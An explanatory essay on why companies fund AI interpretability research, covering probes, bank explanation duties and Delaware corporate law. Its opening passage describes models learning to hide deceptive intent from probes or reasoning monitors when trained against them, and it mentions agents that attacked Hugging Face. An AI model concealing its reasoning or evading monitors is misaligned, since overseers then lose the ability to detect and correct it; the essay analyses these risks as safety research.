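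Suppose that a probe detects deception, and the training process penalizes a model whenever the probe fires. The model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by representing its deception in a form that the probe doesn't detect. Training rewards both changes equally, and the probe no longer fires in either case, so the developer can't use it to tell them apart. Mowshowitz argued in the 2025 essay *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers should never train a model on the tools they use to detect its misbehavior.

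The best evidence for the worry comes from monitoring a model's written reasoning rather than from probes. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that if they penalized a model for stating bad intentions in its reasoning, it could learn to hide them and misbehave anyway. It is less certain whether the same thing happens with probes. Alfano and colleagues treat this as an open question, and they also want to find out whether probe scores can serve as a training signal.

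Goodfire defends its approach by pointing out that developers now train models by feeding in data, hoping the model learns the right lesson, and retraining it with different data if it doesn't. If developers could see more clearly what each step of training does to a model, they could choose better methods and remove specific faults. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to keep interpretability out of training altogether, because developers will change their models anyway and would do better to see the effects.

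The case for rewarding a model for not triggering a probe, a detector that reads its activations, is weaker. Goodfire used a safer method with Ai2's open materials, tracing unwanted behavior to individual training examples. The fixes it tested preserved the broader improvements, and removing a bad example doesn't directly reward the model for fooling a detector. A developer who still wants to use a probe as a reward can reduce the danger by running it on a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training can't alter, and by reserving other probes for a final check.

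Customers may not push companies toward the safer method, because someone who buys a model for its score on an honesty test sees the same score whether the model has become honest or learned to evade the probe. The consequences come later and may affect other people.

### Banks and the duty to explain

If Amodei's argument is right, banks ought to be the best customers for interpretability, since they are rich, cautious and closely regulated. Some are interested. In Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026), *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, a podcast from the trade publication Risk.net, two quantitative analysts at Barclays discuss their own method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. But a bank that develops its own method isn't necessarily a customer for Anthropic or Goodfire. The analysts' purpose is also monitoring, as it was for the companies that built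 probes.

The legal duty to explain decisions is real, but it requires less than Amodei's description might suggest. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has for decades entitled people who are denied credit to the specific reasons. The official commentary on Regulation B, which implements the act, says that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, but that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender that uses a scorecard can comply by listing the items on which the applicant lost the most points.

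European law goes somewhat further. The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain fully automated decisions. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse someone a contract. The court held that the person must be able to understand the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Providing a complicated formula isn't enough, and a company that claims trade secrecy must let a regulator or court weigh that claim. The ruling weakens Rudin's 2018 reading of the law, under which a company might comply with an explanation that didn't match its model.

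The EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems. But the EU has postponed the act's main duties for such systems, so for now companies have more reason to worry about the data-protection rules.

These laws create demand for explanations, but not much demand for mechanistic interpretability. If a bank let a language model decide who got a loan, it would need to know which facts the model had relied on, and research on circuits might eventually make that possible. But the bank can avoid the problem by using the language model only to extract an applicant's income from documents, then making the decision with a scorecard. That is cheaper, and it is what Rudin would recommend. Amodei's market therefore depends on jobs where language models are so much better than simple models that a bank would rather pay for an explanation than do without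 them. There may be many such jobs in fraud investigation or compliance, but consumer lending, where the legal duty is clearest, is probably not one of them.

### What buyers need to understand

The best-selling products so far don't require anyone to understand how a language model works. A probe detects when a model's activations resemble those it produced for past harmful requests, but it doesn't show how the model would have answered, or why. The technique is also older than most of the research described as mechanistic interpretability. Kramár and colleagues trace linear probes to a 2016 paper by Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, published years before Anthropic extracted millions of features from Claude.

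Some of the newer probes are themselves hard to interpret. Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 parameters and a memory that it updates with each token, so the company is using a small opaque network to monitor a large one. Google DeepMind found one of its best designs with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes programs, tests them and improves the ones that score well. These are sensible ways to build a detector. A company that wants to catch hackers will judge a probe by its errors and its cost, and has no commercial reason to care whether a person can understand how it works.

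Debugging requires more understanding, but only of the fault. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI needed to know what had led them to do it, which an earlier alarm would not have shown. Companies also have reason to buy help with safety audits before they release a model. But once engineers have found the cause of a fault and a fix appears to work, the company has less reason to pay for an explanation of everything else the model does.

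Still, one important buyer seems to have been interested in something more ambitious. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during the talks with Goodfire. Cammarata claims that most neurons have one main function. If that is right, a much fuller account of a model could be cheap enough to sell. But if Hilton is right that people understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models, that account is a long way off, and companies can make money from probes for years without getting much closer to it.

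## The case that profit explains little of what the teams study

Probes have become useful products only recently, several years after the teams that build them were formed. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei said that interpretability had had "no commercial application whatsoever" at Anthropic for three or four years. He said it still had none apart from some early trials, but probably would eventually. A distant hope of revenue may have helped justify the spending, but it could hardly have helped researchers choose which circuit to study next. Some people therefore think founders' beliefs, researchers' tastes and the supply of people to hire explain more of what the teams study than expected revenue does.

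### Founders who already had an agenda

Amodei told Fortune (2023) that the group that left OpenAI to start Anthropic believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving, almost without limit, as developers used more computing power, and that computing power alone would not give a model good values. The second belief explains why a new company would pay for safety research before it had customers, though the first was also a good basis for a business.

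Olah brought interpretability to Anthropic after working on it at Google and OpenAI. Google made its money from advertising, and OpenAI had barely begun to sell anything when he left, so the agenda he pursued at all three companies was probably more his than theirs. Cammarata has likewise studied neurons at both OpenAI and Goodfire. Anthropic's large share of the interpretability papers that companies publish also suggests that researchers shape the agenda more than their employers do.

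Amodei gives more weight to competition in explaining how interpretability spread to other companies. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that interpretability often attracts recruits to Anthropic, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He said those companies then start interpretability teams. He thinks some rivals were inspired by the work and others worried about looking less responsible. He calls this strategy a "race to the top" and accepts that Anthropic loses an advantage each time the strategy succeeds.

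A chief executive has an interest in describing his company as driven by conviction. But his claim that the early work earned nothing is easy to believe, because the team spent much of its first few years on tiny models that nobody would buy. If the rest of his account is right, conviction explains the first team's work better than that of the later teams.

### Moon rockets and missiles

Researchers' beliefs about their work don't establish why companies pay for it. *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, a 2024 post by a writer who goes by plex, started an argument about this on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. At its peak, the space race took 4.4% of the US federal budget. This surprised plex until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket on a chosen part of the moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. The engineers could sincerely care about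 exploration even though the government funded their work for its use in missiles.

Plex suspected that something similar explained why interpretability was coming to dominate alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Engineers who could see inside a network might notice where it was inefficient and build a stronger one. Companies would then have a reason to favor interpretability over other safety work, and the researchers could tell themselves a more inspiring story than that they were improving a product. The analogy assumes that the researchers are sincere, so their sincerity doesn't count against it.

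Several readers disputed the history. One noted that less than half of the Apollo budget went to launch vehicles and a similar amount went to spacecraft, which were little use for delivering nuclear weapons. NASA also tended to adapt existing military rockets, whereas the analogy would require the military to have adapted NASA's. Another reader thought the main purpose was to show neutral countries that the American system was superior. Plex agreed that most of NASA's work had no direct military use, but doubted that the agency would have had nearly as much money without the overlap. If prestige was the main purpose, then by analogy companies may fund interpretability for their reputation, which is closer to Amodei's story about recruits than to plex's about stronger models.

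A more damaging objection came from a commenter who didn't think anyone had used interpretability to make a major advance in capabilities that wouldn't have happened anyway. Plex suggested two possible exceptions, Anthropic's steering vectors and Hyena, a design for processing long texts with less computation. The commenter was skeptical of designs like Hyena in general and replied that steering with sparse autoencoders wasn't obviously better than other kinds of steering. The misuse probes that companies have since adopted are also weak support for plex's argument, because detecting misuse doesn't make a model more capable. Goodfire's plan to use interpretability during training is much closer to what plex had in mind.

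The same commenter suggested, more simply, that the field is popular because researchers can make progress in it. Interpretability offers well-defined projects and quick feedback, while many other approaches that might help with very powerful AI are "utterly soul grinding to work on." Before a line of research has produced strong results, whether a company invests in it may depend on its research leaders' tastes, or on whether a good researcher who wants to do the work happens to be free. Altman's interest in Cammarata's neurons, which The Information reported, might be an example of such a taste, although he was also discussing a purchase at the time.

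This is a weak defense of the field. The commenter often argues that researchers choose problems where progress is easy to measure, and that more of them should take on problems where it is hard. Another participant, who had talked to a fair number of newcomers, said that interpretability also seemed less weird to academics than other alignment work. Plex accepted that this could easily be the main cause. If it is, moving the research out of companies would not by itself get anyone to work on the harder problems.

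### Research as a training ground

Another commenter on LessWrong shared much of plex's suspicion, and was sympathetic to the idea that a large part of the safety work at AI companies happens for commercial reasons and does almost nothing to prevent an AI takeover. But the commenter was "quite skeptical" that mechanistic interpretability got much more funding because it was a good commercial bet in its own right. They guessed that direct commercial value accounted for less than half of the funding for company staff who were supposed to be working on takeover risk.

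The writer based that guess on personal experience and on what the teams tend to work on, and gave no figures. The writer still accepted recruitment and lighter regulation as indirect motives, and added that a safety team might help satisfy existing employees who care about safety.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a different indirect motive. He argued that mechanistic interpretability is commercially valuable mainly because it trains people to become ordinary machine-learning engineers better than any other alignment research does. Someone who has spent a year running large models and training sparse autoencoders can do many other jobs at an AI company. Habryka was confident that a good number of young researchers choose the field partly for this reason.

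When the skeptical commenter asked whether he meant that companies fund interpretability to train future product engineers, Habryka made a more modest claim. He said that many people want to do the work because the skills lead to very well-paid jobs. He also said that Anthropic and Google DeepMind like to support internships and mentoring in the field because they know how to judge the work and think these recruits are more likely to move to other teams later. He mentioned MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, including Nanda.

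The skeptic doubted that anyone at Google DeepMind thought about interpretability hires in this way, or that the company supported Nanda's mentoring in order to find product engineers, but found this motive more plausible for junior hiring at Anthropic. Habryka conceded that Nanda had unusual freedom, but thought the company would be less happy about the mentoring if other machine-learning researchers didn't respect the results. Someone else pointed out that causation could run the other way, since people who already enjoy machine-learning engineering may move toward safety research that uses it.

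Nobody in the exchange had records of where interpretability researchers go next, which would help settle this. Even if Habryka is right, his argument explains only part of what the teams study. It explains why a company might prefer projects with a lot of engineering to ones that are mostly philosophy or pure mathematics, but not why a team would map a model's features instead of building a probe, since both teach useful skills.

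In a later review of the post, plex still thought that interpretability could make models much more capable, but acknowledged that commenters had found other reasons for its popularity, including the job training and how easy companies find the work to evaluate.

### Insights that nobody can put a price on

Interpretability might also help companies in ways that are hard to trace. One reader thought that Olah's work had shaped how a huge number of people understand neural networks and probably improved many of their decisions about building them. The reader compared it to a good linear algebra textbook, which must have helped machine-learning research even though nobody can name a breakthrough it caused.

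The commenter who had doubted the effect on capabilities answered that this would make the profit motive a worse explanation. An organization ruled by incentives funds work whose results it can measure and credit to someone. It tends to neglect work with large but diffuse benefits, which people often do as "a labor of love." So if interpretability is commercially valuable mainly because it gives engineers better intuitions, a company that cared only about profit would probably spend too little on it. The company may neglect this work even if it, rather than outsiders, gets much of the gain, because no manager can show where the gain came from.

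Another participant replied that a company can follow incentives without being short-sighted. Leaders at Amazon and Facebook accept years of apparently wasted effort because they expect it to pay off, and a company might likewise fund interpretability to prepare for future problems. The counterargument was that a leader usually has exceptional vision about only one or two parts of a company, and local incentives shape the rest. Anthropic's leaders plainly have strong views about interpretability, so the company could be one of the exceptions. But either a long-term vision of profit or a conviction about safety would have led a founder to pay Olah's team for years without asking for a product.

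### What employees say about their reasons

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explains in unusual detail why a person worried about AI would join a company that builds it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, after almost seven years to help design Claude's character at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits, and thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk. He took the job because he thought it might be the best way for him to help, and because he trusted Anthropic's attitude to safety more than that of some competitors.

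Carlsmith doesn't work on interpretability, so his essay is evidence about the kind of person Anthropic attracts, not about how its interpretability team chooses problems. It shows that a sincere employee can take commercial pressure seriously. He worries that the company may be an echo chamber, that he could come to depend on his salary, and that owning shares could make him less willing to push for things that would hurt sales. He is also wary of plans that rely on Anthropic doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

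In the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why Carlsmith would accept shares when he might one day have to judge whether a model was safe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real and that refusing the shares would remove much of it. He decided to accept them for now, partly so that he could donate more and partly for his own and his family's security.

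Another Anthropic employee said that when he argued inside the company for something commercially costly, he rarely thought about his shares. He believed that his social circle and his stable, high-status job biased him far more. A reader replied that people often don't notice what influences them, and the employee accepted that outsiders had good reason to doubt him. He had also made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity, which is better evidence than his impression of his motives. If he is right about the sources of his bias, removing the financial incentive would still leave employees under pressure to agree with their colleagues.

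### When the company chooses the believers

None of this evidence rules out the influence of profit, because a company chooses which researchers to hire, and so which beliefs its team holds. Suppose 100 qualified people want to do interpretability research because they fear dangerous AI. Fifty want to build monitors, and fifty want a complete account of how networks compute. A company that needs monitors for its product has ten jobs, so it hires ten people who want to build monitors. All ten can truthfully say that money had nothing to do with their choice of topic, but the company's commercial needs determined what the team studies.

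Selection continues after hiring. The skeptical commenter in the debate over *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* observed that a company can give a line of research more support because it is useful, and that people can then overestimate how much it does for safety. Some employees also reason that because their company's success is good for the world, commercially useful work must be good too.

Anthropic's strategy encourages that reasoning. In a reply to critics, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says that the race to the top works far better when the company setting the example is at the frontier. If so, nearly anything that keeps Anthropic ahead also serves its mission. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. The belief can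 have this effect even if it is entirely sincere.

An observer can distinguish conviction from profit as a motive only when the two would lead to different choices. Amodei lists choices that he says helped safety and cost Anthropic money, including supporting California's AI safety law, maintaining strict biological safeguards, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that the costs were substantial, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of these choices.

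A decision that loses money can still benefit a company later. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months, just before ChatGPT appeared, and that the delay had "real commercial consequences" but set the company's culture. That culture now helps it recruit. Decisions like this one also concern products and policy, so they are only indirect evidence about which interpretability projects the company would fund at a loss.

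A better test would compare how projects are staffed. Before managers assign staff, researchers could rank the proposed projects by how much each would reduce danger, and someone outside the team could estimate each one's commercial value. If projects with the same safety ranking got more staff when they were worth more to the business, the company would be steering the research, even if the researchers were sincere. If commercial value made no difference, beliefs would be the better explanation. The test would have to include rejected proposals, because published papers come only from funded projects. It would not detect steering through earlier hiring decisions, so it would help to have outside researchers rank the same list.

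Without such records, the most informative cases are changes of direction. If researchers lose support for a project and continue it elsewhere, the company probably lost interest before they did. If they say that disappointing results changed their minds, and staffing then shifts, their beliefs about the research are a more likely cause. The recent moves toward monitoring are hard to interpret because a better monitor helps both safety and sales. But Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team is also continuing some basic science of how models think and generalize. Much of that work has no obvious customer, so what happens to it when money is short will be better evidence of motive than what happens to the probes.

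## Does company law require directors to maximize profit?

In Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, directors have a duty to seek the greatest long-term value for shareholders, a doctrine lawyers call shareholder primacy. Travis Laster, a judge on the state's business court, explained this duty in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024). But judges rarely ask whether a particular decision was the best way to fulfill it, so directors don't have to prove that they put every dollar to its most profitable use, though people often claim they must. A board that wants to pay for interpretability research therefore has little to fear from the courts, even if the research has no obvious customer.

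### Ford's dividend and Wrigley's lights

People who think the law puts profit first usually cite *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.*, a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. Ford had paid special dividends of at least $10 million a year from 1913 to 1915, according to Quimbee's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*, a summary for law students. In 1916 Henry Ford, who owned most of the shares, announced that the company would stop paying them, spend its profits on a huge expansion that included an iron smelter, and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. The company had plenty of money, with $54 million in cash and municipal bonds and $20 million in liabilities, according to Casebriefs' *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co*. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the company and had started a rival one, sued.

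Ford testified that the company had made too much profit and that he wanted to share the benefits with workers and the public. He could have argued that cheaper cars would sell in greater numbers and eventually make more money. In a law review article on the case, Kawaguchi quotes the law professor Todd Henderson, who ranked Ford's testimony "among the worst testimony given by any corporate defendant in any trial."

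The court ordered Ford to pay a dividend of about $19 million and declared, in the ruling's best-known sentence, that companies exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders." But it also overturned a lower court's order blocking the expansion, because judges are not business experts and the plan might well pay off. An interpretability budget is more like the expansion than the withheld dividend, since it is an investment with an uncertain return. Even under this ruling, the one critics of corporate greed know best, a court would probably allow it.

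*Shlensky v. Wrigley* shows how far this deference can go. William Shlensky, a Chicago lawyer with two shares in the Cubs baseball team, sued in 1966 to make the team install lights and play at night. Every other major-league team already played night games, and Studybuddy Pro's *Shlensky v. Wrigley* records that 932 of that year's 1,620 games took place at night. Philip Wrigley, who owned 80% of the Cubs, considered baseball a daytime sport and worried about the neighborhood around the park. According to the Illinois Courts' history of the case, he had once planned to install lights in 1942 but donated the steel to the war effort the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

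An Illinois appeals court rejected Shlensky's suit in 1968. The judges supplied their own business reasons for Wrigley's choice not to install lights, suggesting that a declining neighborhood could keep fans away and reduce the value of the park. Shlensky also hadn't shown that night games would earn more than the lights would cost. The court would not interfere because he had not shown fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest.

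### What a suing shareholder must prove

*Shlensky* rests on the business judgment rule, under which courts presume that directors' informed, good-faith, disinterested decisions should stand. Laster explains the rule by separating what the law expects of directors from the test a judge applies afterward. Similarly, a school might tell its teachers to grade fairly but change a grade only if someone shows that the teacher took a bribe.

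To overcome the presumption in Delaware, a shareholder has to establish at least one of the following:

- Most of the directors had a personal stake in the decision, or depended on someone who did.
- They were grossly negligent in informing themselves.
- They acted in bad faith, for example by knowingly pursuing some aim other than the company's good.
- The decision was so one-sided that no rational person could think it helped the company.

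If the shareholder succeeds, the directors usually have to prove that their actions were entirely fair. Few suits get that far. The claim normally belongs to the company, so the shareholder must first ask the board to sue, or show that the directors couldn't consider the request impartially. Most large companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

Judges apply a stricter test to some decisions, particularly when directors defend the company against a takeover or sell it. They ask whether the board acted reasonably, not just whether a rational person could have agreed with it. The two Delaware cases people most often cite for a duty to maximize profit both applied this test.

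### Revlon's noteholders and craigslist's culture

In 1985 the cosmetics company Revlon tried to avoid a takeover by Pantry Pride, in part by giving shareholders notes, a form of debt, in exchange for 10 million shares. Later the board agreed to sell the company to Forstmann Little, an investment firm, for $57.25 a share. Pantry Pride had offered $56.25 and promised to beat any Forstmann bid. But the market value of the notes had fallen, and Forstmann had promised to support it.

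The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that Revlon's directors had breached their duty. Once they had decided to sell the company, their job was to get shareholders the best price, and the noteholders were entitled only to what their contract promised. Before a sale, a board may help creditors, employees or the public if there are "rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders." During a cash auction, the board can no longer justify such help on that basis, because the shareholders will soon have no stake in the company's future.

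The board of an ordinary company that sells interpretability tools can turn down a high takeover offer if it honestly believes the company is worth more on its own. But if it puts the company up for sale and receives cash bids of $5 billion and $4 billion, it can't choose the lower bid on the grounds that the bidder promised to publish the research.

The craigslist case came closer to ordinary business strategy. *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010) describes craigslist as a company that ran its website largely as a community service. It had about 34 employees and charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster owned most of the shares. eBay had bought the remaining 28.4%, then launched a competing site in 2007.

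Newmark and Buckmaster responded with three measures. A rights plan, or "poison pill," made it harder for eBay to buy more shares or sell the ones it had. A share offer reduced eBay's stake to 24.9% after eBay declined to take part. A staggered board, which put only some directors up for election each year, kept eBay from electing a director on its own. The two men said the rights plan would protect craigslist's culture from eBay after they died.

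Chandler struck down the first two measures and left the staggered board in place. He wrote that directors who choose the for-profit form must promote the company's value for its stockholders, and that the "Inc." in the company's name "has to mean at least that." The law firm Morris James' note *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) concludes that anyone who wants to run a company as a hobby should be careful whose money they take.

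However, Chandler didn't order craigslist to charge for more ads. The two men had gone without that income for years and could continue to. They lost because they had used their power as directors against another shareholder and defended this by appealing to a corporate culture they didn't connect to the company's value. A research budget that treats all shareholders alike would be much harder to challenge.

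### Hobby Lobby and Meta

The US Supreme Court seemed to take the opposite view in *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014). A family that owned a chain of craft stores objected on religious grounds to paying for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance, and the court ruled for the family. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that modern corporate law doesn't require companies to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else," and noted that many companies support charities with their owners' approval.

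That remark carries less weight than its source suggests. The case was about a federal statute on religious freedom, while directors' duties come mainly from state law. The family also controlled the company, so no investor was asking for more profit. Alito's remark is therefore easy to reconcile with Chandler's ruling. Owners who agree can give up as much profit as they like, but a minority shareholder who objects may have a claim.

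*McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* tested whether shareholders could use the same duty to make a company less harmful. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that most investors own shares in many companies and so do best when the whole economy does well. He said Meta's directors therefore had a duty to these investors not to raise Meta's profits by harming everyone else. He cited news reports that Meta's own research had linked Instagram to worse body image in one in three teenage girls.

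Laster dismissed the suit. He wrote that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company, not as owners of a broad portfolio or members of the public. Directors may consider society's interests as a way to increase the company's value, and often should, since a company that becomes a pariah won't prosper for long. He also noted that a company's charter can give directors a different duty, and drafted a clause that would do so.

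Laster accepts the economic argument that companies do too little research when other people share the benefits, but his ruling does not require directors to make up the shortfall. A shareholder who sued to make Meta publish more interpretability research for the public's sake would lose, as McRitchie did.

*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), a commentary on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls the result unsurprising but expresses concern about Laster's broad language. That language could cast doubt on the accepted view that a board may choose to reduce harms outside the company even though no one can force it to. For a research budget, the board's freedom to choose matters more than the duty McRitchie wanted.

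### A $200 million interpretability budget

Suppose a Delaware company makes $40 billion a year in profit, about as much as Meta did in 2021, and its board approves $200 million a year for interpretability research. That is half a percent of profit. A shareholder sues, saying the research will never bring in more than $50 million a year.

The board's minutes show that the directors heard from the heads of research and finance. The directors expected the work to find dangerous faults before release, to help with recruiting and the company's reputation, and perhaps to produce cheaper monitoring tools. No director had a personal interest in the decision. Even if the shareholder's estimate was reasonable, the suit would probably fail before trial, because the judge would decide only whether a rational director could have expected a benefit, not which forecast was better.

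Safety alone could give the board a business reason to fund interpretability research. If a serious security failure would cost the company $10 billion, research costing $200 million a year breaks even by reducing the yearly chance of such a failure by two percentage points (0.02 × $10 billion = $200 million). Nobody can measure that reduction reliably, but the uncertainty helps the board because a shareholder who challenges the decision has to show that it was irrational.

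Directors can also give up a short-term gain to protect the company's reputation. Laster discusses a company that bought back retired executives' shares cheaply just before a profitable sale, which gained the other shareholders $60 million. The directors could have let the retirees keep their shares, he writes, if they believed that treating retirees well would make current employees work harder and stay longer. The business judgment rule would have protected either choice.

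Now suppose the directors had instead written in the minutes, "We expect no benefit to shareholders, now or later, and are doing this only for humanity." The shareholder would then have evidence that they knowingly pursued an aim other than shareholder benefit, which is one way to prove bad faith. *Newmark* would be the closest precedent, and a judge might stop the spending. But the shareholder might still lose, because Delaware's statute lets companies donate to scientific and charitable causes, and courts have accepted gifts of reasonable size. A court might accept a gift of half a percent of profit, but almost certainly not one of half of all profit.

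A competent lawyer would stop the board from writing that sentence in the first place. The rule therefore probably affects how companies justify their research more than how much of it they do. It also makes motives harder to judge from outside. Directors who care only about safety still have good reason to describe interpretability as an investment, so a business rationale in a company's documents is weak evidence that profit drove the decision. (The law gives more room to a public benefit corporation such as Anthropic, whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose.)

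### Whether an unenforced duty is a duty

Lynn Stout, a law professor, thought the duty to maximize profit was largely a myth. In a 2008 article she urged law schools to stop teaching *Dodge v. Ford*. As Jalopnik recounts, she treated its famous sentence on profit as an offhand remark, since the majority owner's unfair treatment of the minority was enough reason to order the dividend. She added that Delaware courts had hardly ever cited the case for that sentence, and that the business judgment rule lets directors give up profit for other goals unless they are selling the company.

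Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, argued in a 2015 article that directors "must make stockholder welfare their sole end," although they have wide discretion over how to pursue it. Laster quotes the article at length. Strine thought the opposing view was mistaken and harmful, and worried that people who held it would expect companies to restrain themselves. He argued that companies will seek profit by every legal means, so anyone who wants to protect workers or the environment should do so through legislation.

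By 2021 Strine was more sympathetic to people who wanted to change corporate law, partly because companies had used their power to weaken regulation. But he still held that existing law put stockholders first.

Strine describes Delaware law more accurately, especially after *Newmark* and *McRitchie*, but Stout was right that it seldom decides anything. Both would expect the $200 million budget to survive. They differ more over a board that would rather not spend the money. Stout thought such a board could not use the law as an excuse for putting profit first, while Strine would expect it to put profit first and would look to legislators for a remedy.

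Legislation would have real force, because Delaware directors can't treat a fine as an ordinary business cost. Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers," and Laster adds that directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal to the company. If a statute required developers to examine their models' internals before release, a board couldn't skip the work and pay the penalty, even if that were cheaper.

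### Whether shareholders want only money

People also disagree about what the law ought to require. Milton Friedman argued in a 1970 essay in the New York Times Magazine that executives work for the owners, who generally want as much money as possible within the law and ordinary ethics. In his view, an executive who spends company money on a social cause is in effect taxing shareholders and deciding how to use the proceeds. He thought the executive should instead pay shareholders the money and let each one decide what to support.

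Friedman's argument works well for an ordinary donation, such as $1 million to a museum, because shareholders could give the same amount themselves. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales pointed out that many harms are much cheaper to prevent than to undo. Suppose a factory saves $1 million by polluting a river, and cleaning the river costs $3 million. Shareholders who care about the river would rather give up the $1 million than receive it and pay for the cleanup. Hart and Zingales concluded that companies should pursue what their shareholders value, not only money, and should let them vote on such choices.

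Interpretability research on a closed model fits their argument unusually well. A shareholder can donate a larger dividend to a university, but the university can't study the activations of a model it can't access. Friedman's solution works better for general methods that researchers can develop on open models.

But shareholders may not agree about what they value. Laster cites the law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who doubt that shareholders will settle social problems they can't settle as voters. Some investors in an AI company would probably vote for more safety research, others for faster releases. The proposal also assumes that shareholders' votes count, which isn't always true at the companies that build AI.

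### Pressure from outside the courts

Investors can press for profit without suing. They can sell their shares, vote against directors or refuse to provide new capital. Refusing capital matters most to a company that can't yet pay for its computing power from its profits.

How hard they press on one research team depends largely on the size of the company. Suppose investors expect a return of 8% a year and believe that closing the team would save $200 million every year from now on. To them, the saving is worth

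$200 million / 0.08 = $2.5 billion

before tax. That is 0.25% of the value of a $1 trillion company but 25% of the value of a $10 billion one. A buyer often has to pay 20% to 40% above the market price to take over a company. Closing the team could cover much of that premium at the smaller company, so a board that kept the team open would be inviting a bid. At the larger company, investors would hardly notice.

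Executive pay also encourages a focus on profit. Meta gives its executives large grants of stock, and the rules described in Laster's opinion required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its shares and directors who were also employees to own at least $4 million. Delaware courts generally approve of such holdings because they give directors the same interest as other shareholders. The law therefore helps create a financial incentive to pursue profit, and this incentive influences directors more than the courts do.

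The incentive to cut this budget is still small. An executive with $20 million in shares of the $1 trillion company would gain about $50,000 if its value rose by 0.25%. A bonus that depends on this year's profit could be a stronger incentive, since research costs money now and any benefits come later. Some evidence suggests that companies cut research to meet earnings targets.

### Founders who hold the votes

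At Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, ordinary shareholders can't replace the board. Meta's public shares carry one vote each, while insiders hold shares that carry ten. According to Laster, Mark Zuckerberg owned only 13.6% of the company but had firm majority control. If all his shares carried ten votes and everyone else's carried one, he would have 136 votes for every 100 Meta shares, and the other shareholders would have 86.

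Alphabet has a similar structure, with a third class of shares that carry no votes. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half of the votes, and the company has long warned investors that their influence is limited. No outsider can take over either company without the founders' consent. Investors can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive to pay employees in stock, but they can't dismiss a board that funds research they consider wasteful.

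This protects unprofitable research only if the founder wants it. Zuckerberg's shares were worth about $67.6 billion, so he had more to lose from a falling share price than anyone else at Meta. McRitchie alleged that Zuckerberg had used his control to keep people on Meta's platforms at the expense of their safety. In 2022 the board opposed four shareholder proposals on social harms, including one on mental health, and none could have passed without Zuckerberg's votes. The board pointed to $5 billion in safety spending. McRitchie answered that Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

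Founder control therefore makes the founder's priorities more important. Zuckerberg could pay for ten years of interpretability research with no product planned, or close the team tomorrow, and other shareholders could do little about either. Meta and Alphabet are poor examples of companies whose shareholders force them to put profit first, so if they neglect a line of research, the people in charge have probably chosen to.

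### Delaware's changes in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025, Delaware gave controlling shareholders more protection through a law known as SB 21, which created safe harbors for their deals with the companies they control. The state's highest court upheld the law in February 2026, including its application to earlier deals, according to Perla, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law*.

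SB 21 would matter if a founder had his company buy an interpretability startup that he owned. He would be on both sides of the deal, so the business judgment rule wouldn't ordinarily protect it, and he might have to prove that the price was fair. Under the new law, approval by informed directors with no stake in the deal can be enough to protect him from damages, as Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) explains. An ordinary research budget involves no such conflict, and SB 21 didn't change directors' duty to seek long-term value for shareholders.

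Politics also makes a stricter duty unlikely. *Open for Business* (Bell, Kristy and colleagues) connects the ruling with fears of "DExit," companies leaving for other states. Texas wrote a version of the business judgment rule into its statutes in 2025. A state that made it easier to sue directors over research spending, or the lack of it, would risk losing companies to states that didn't.

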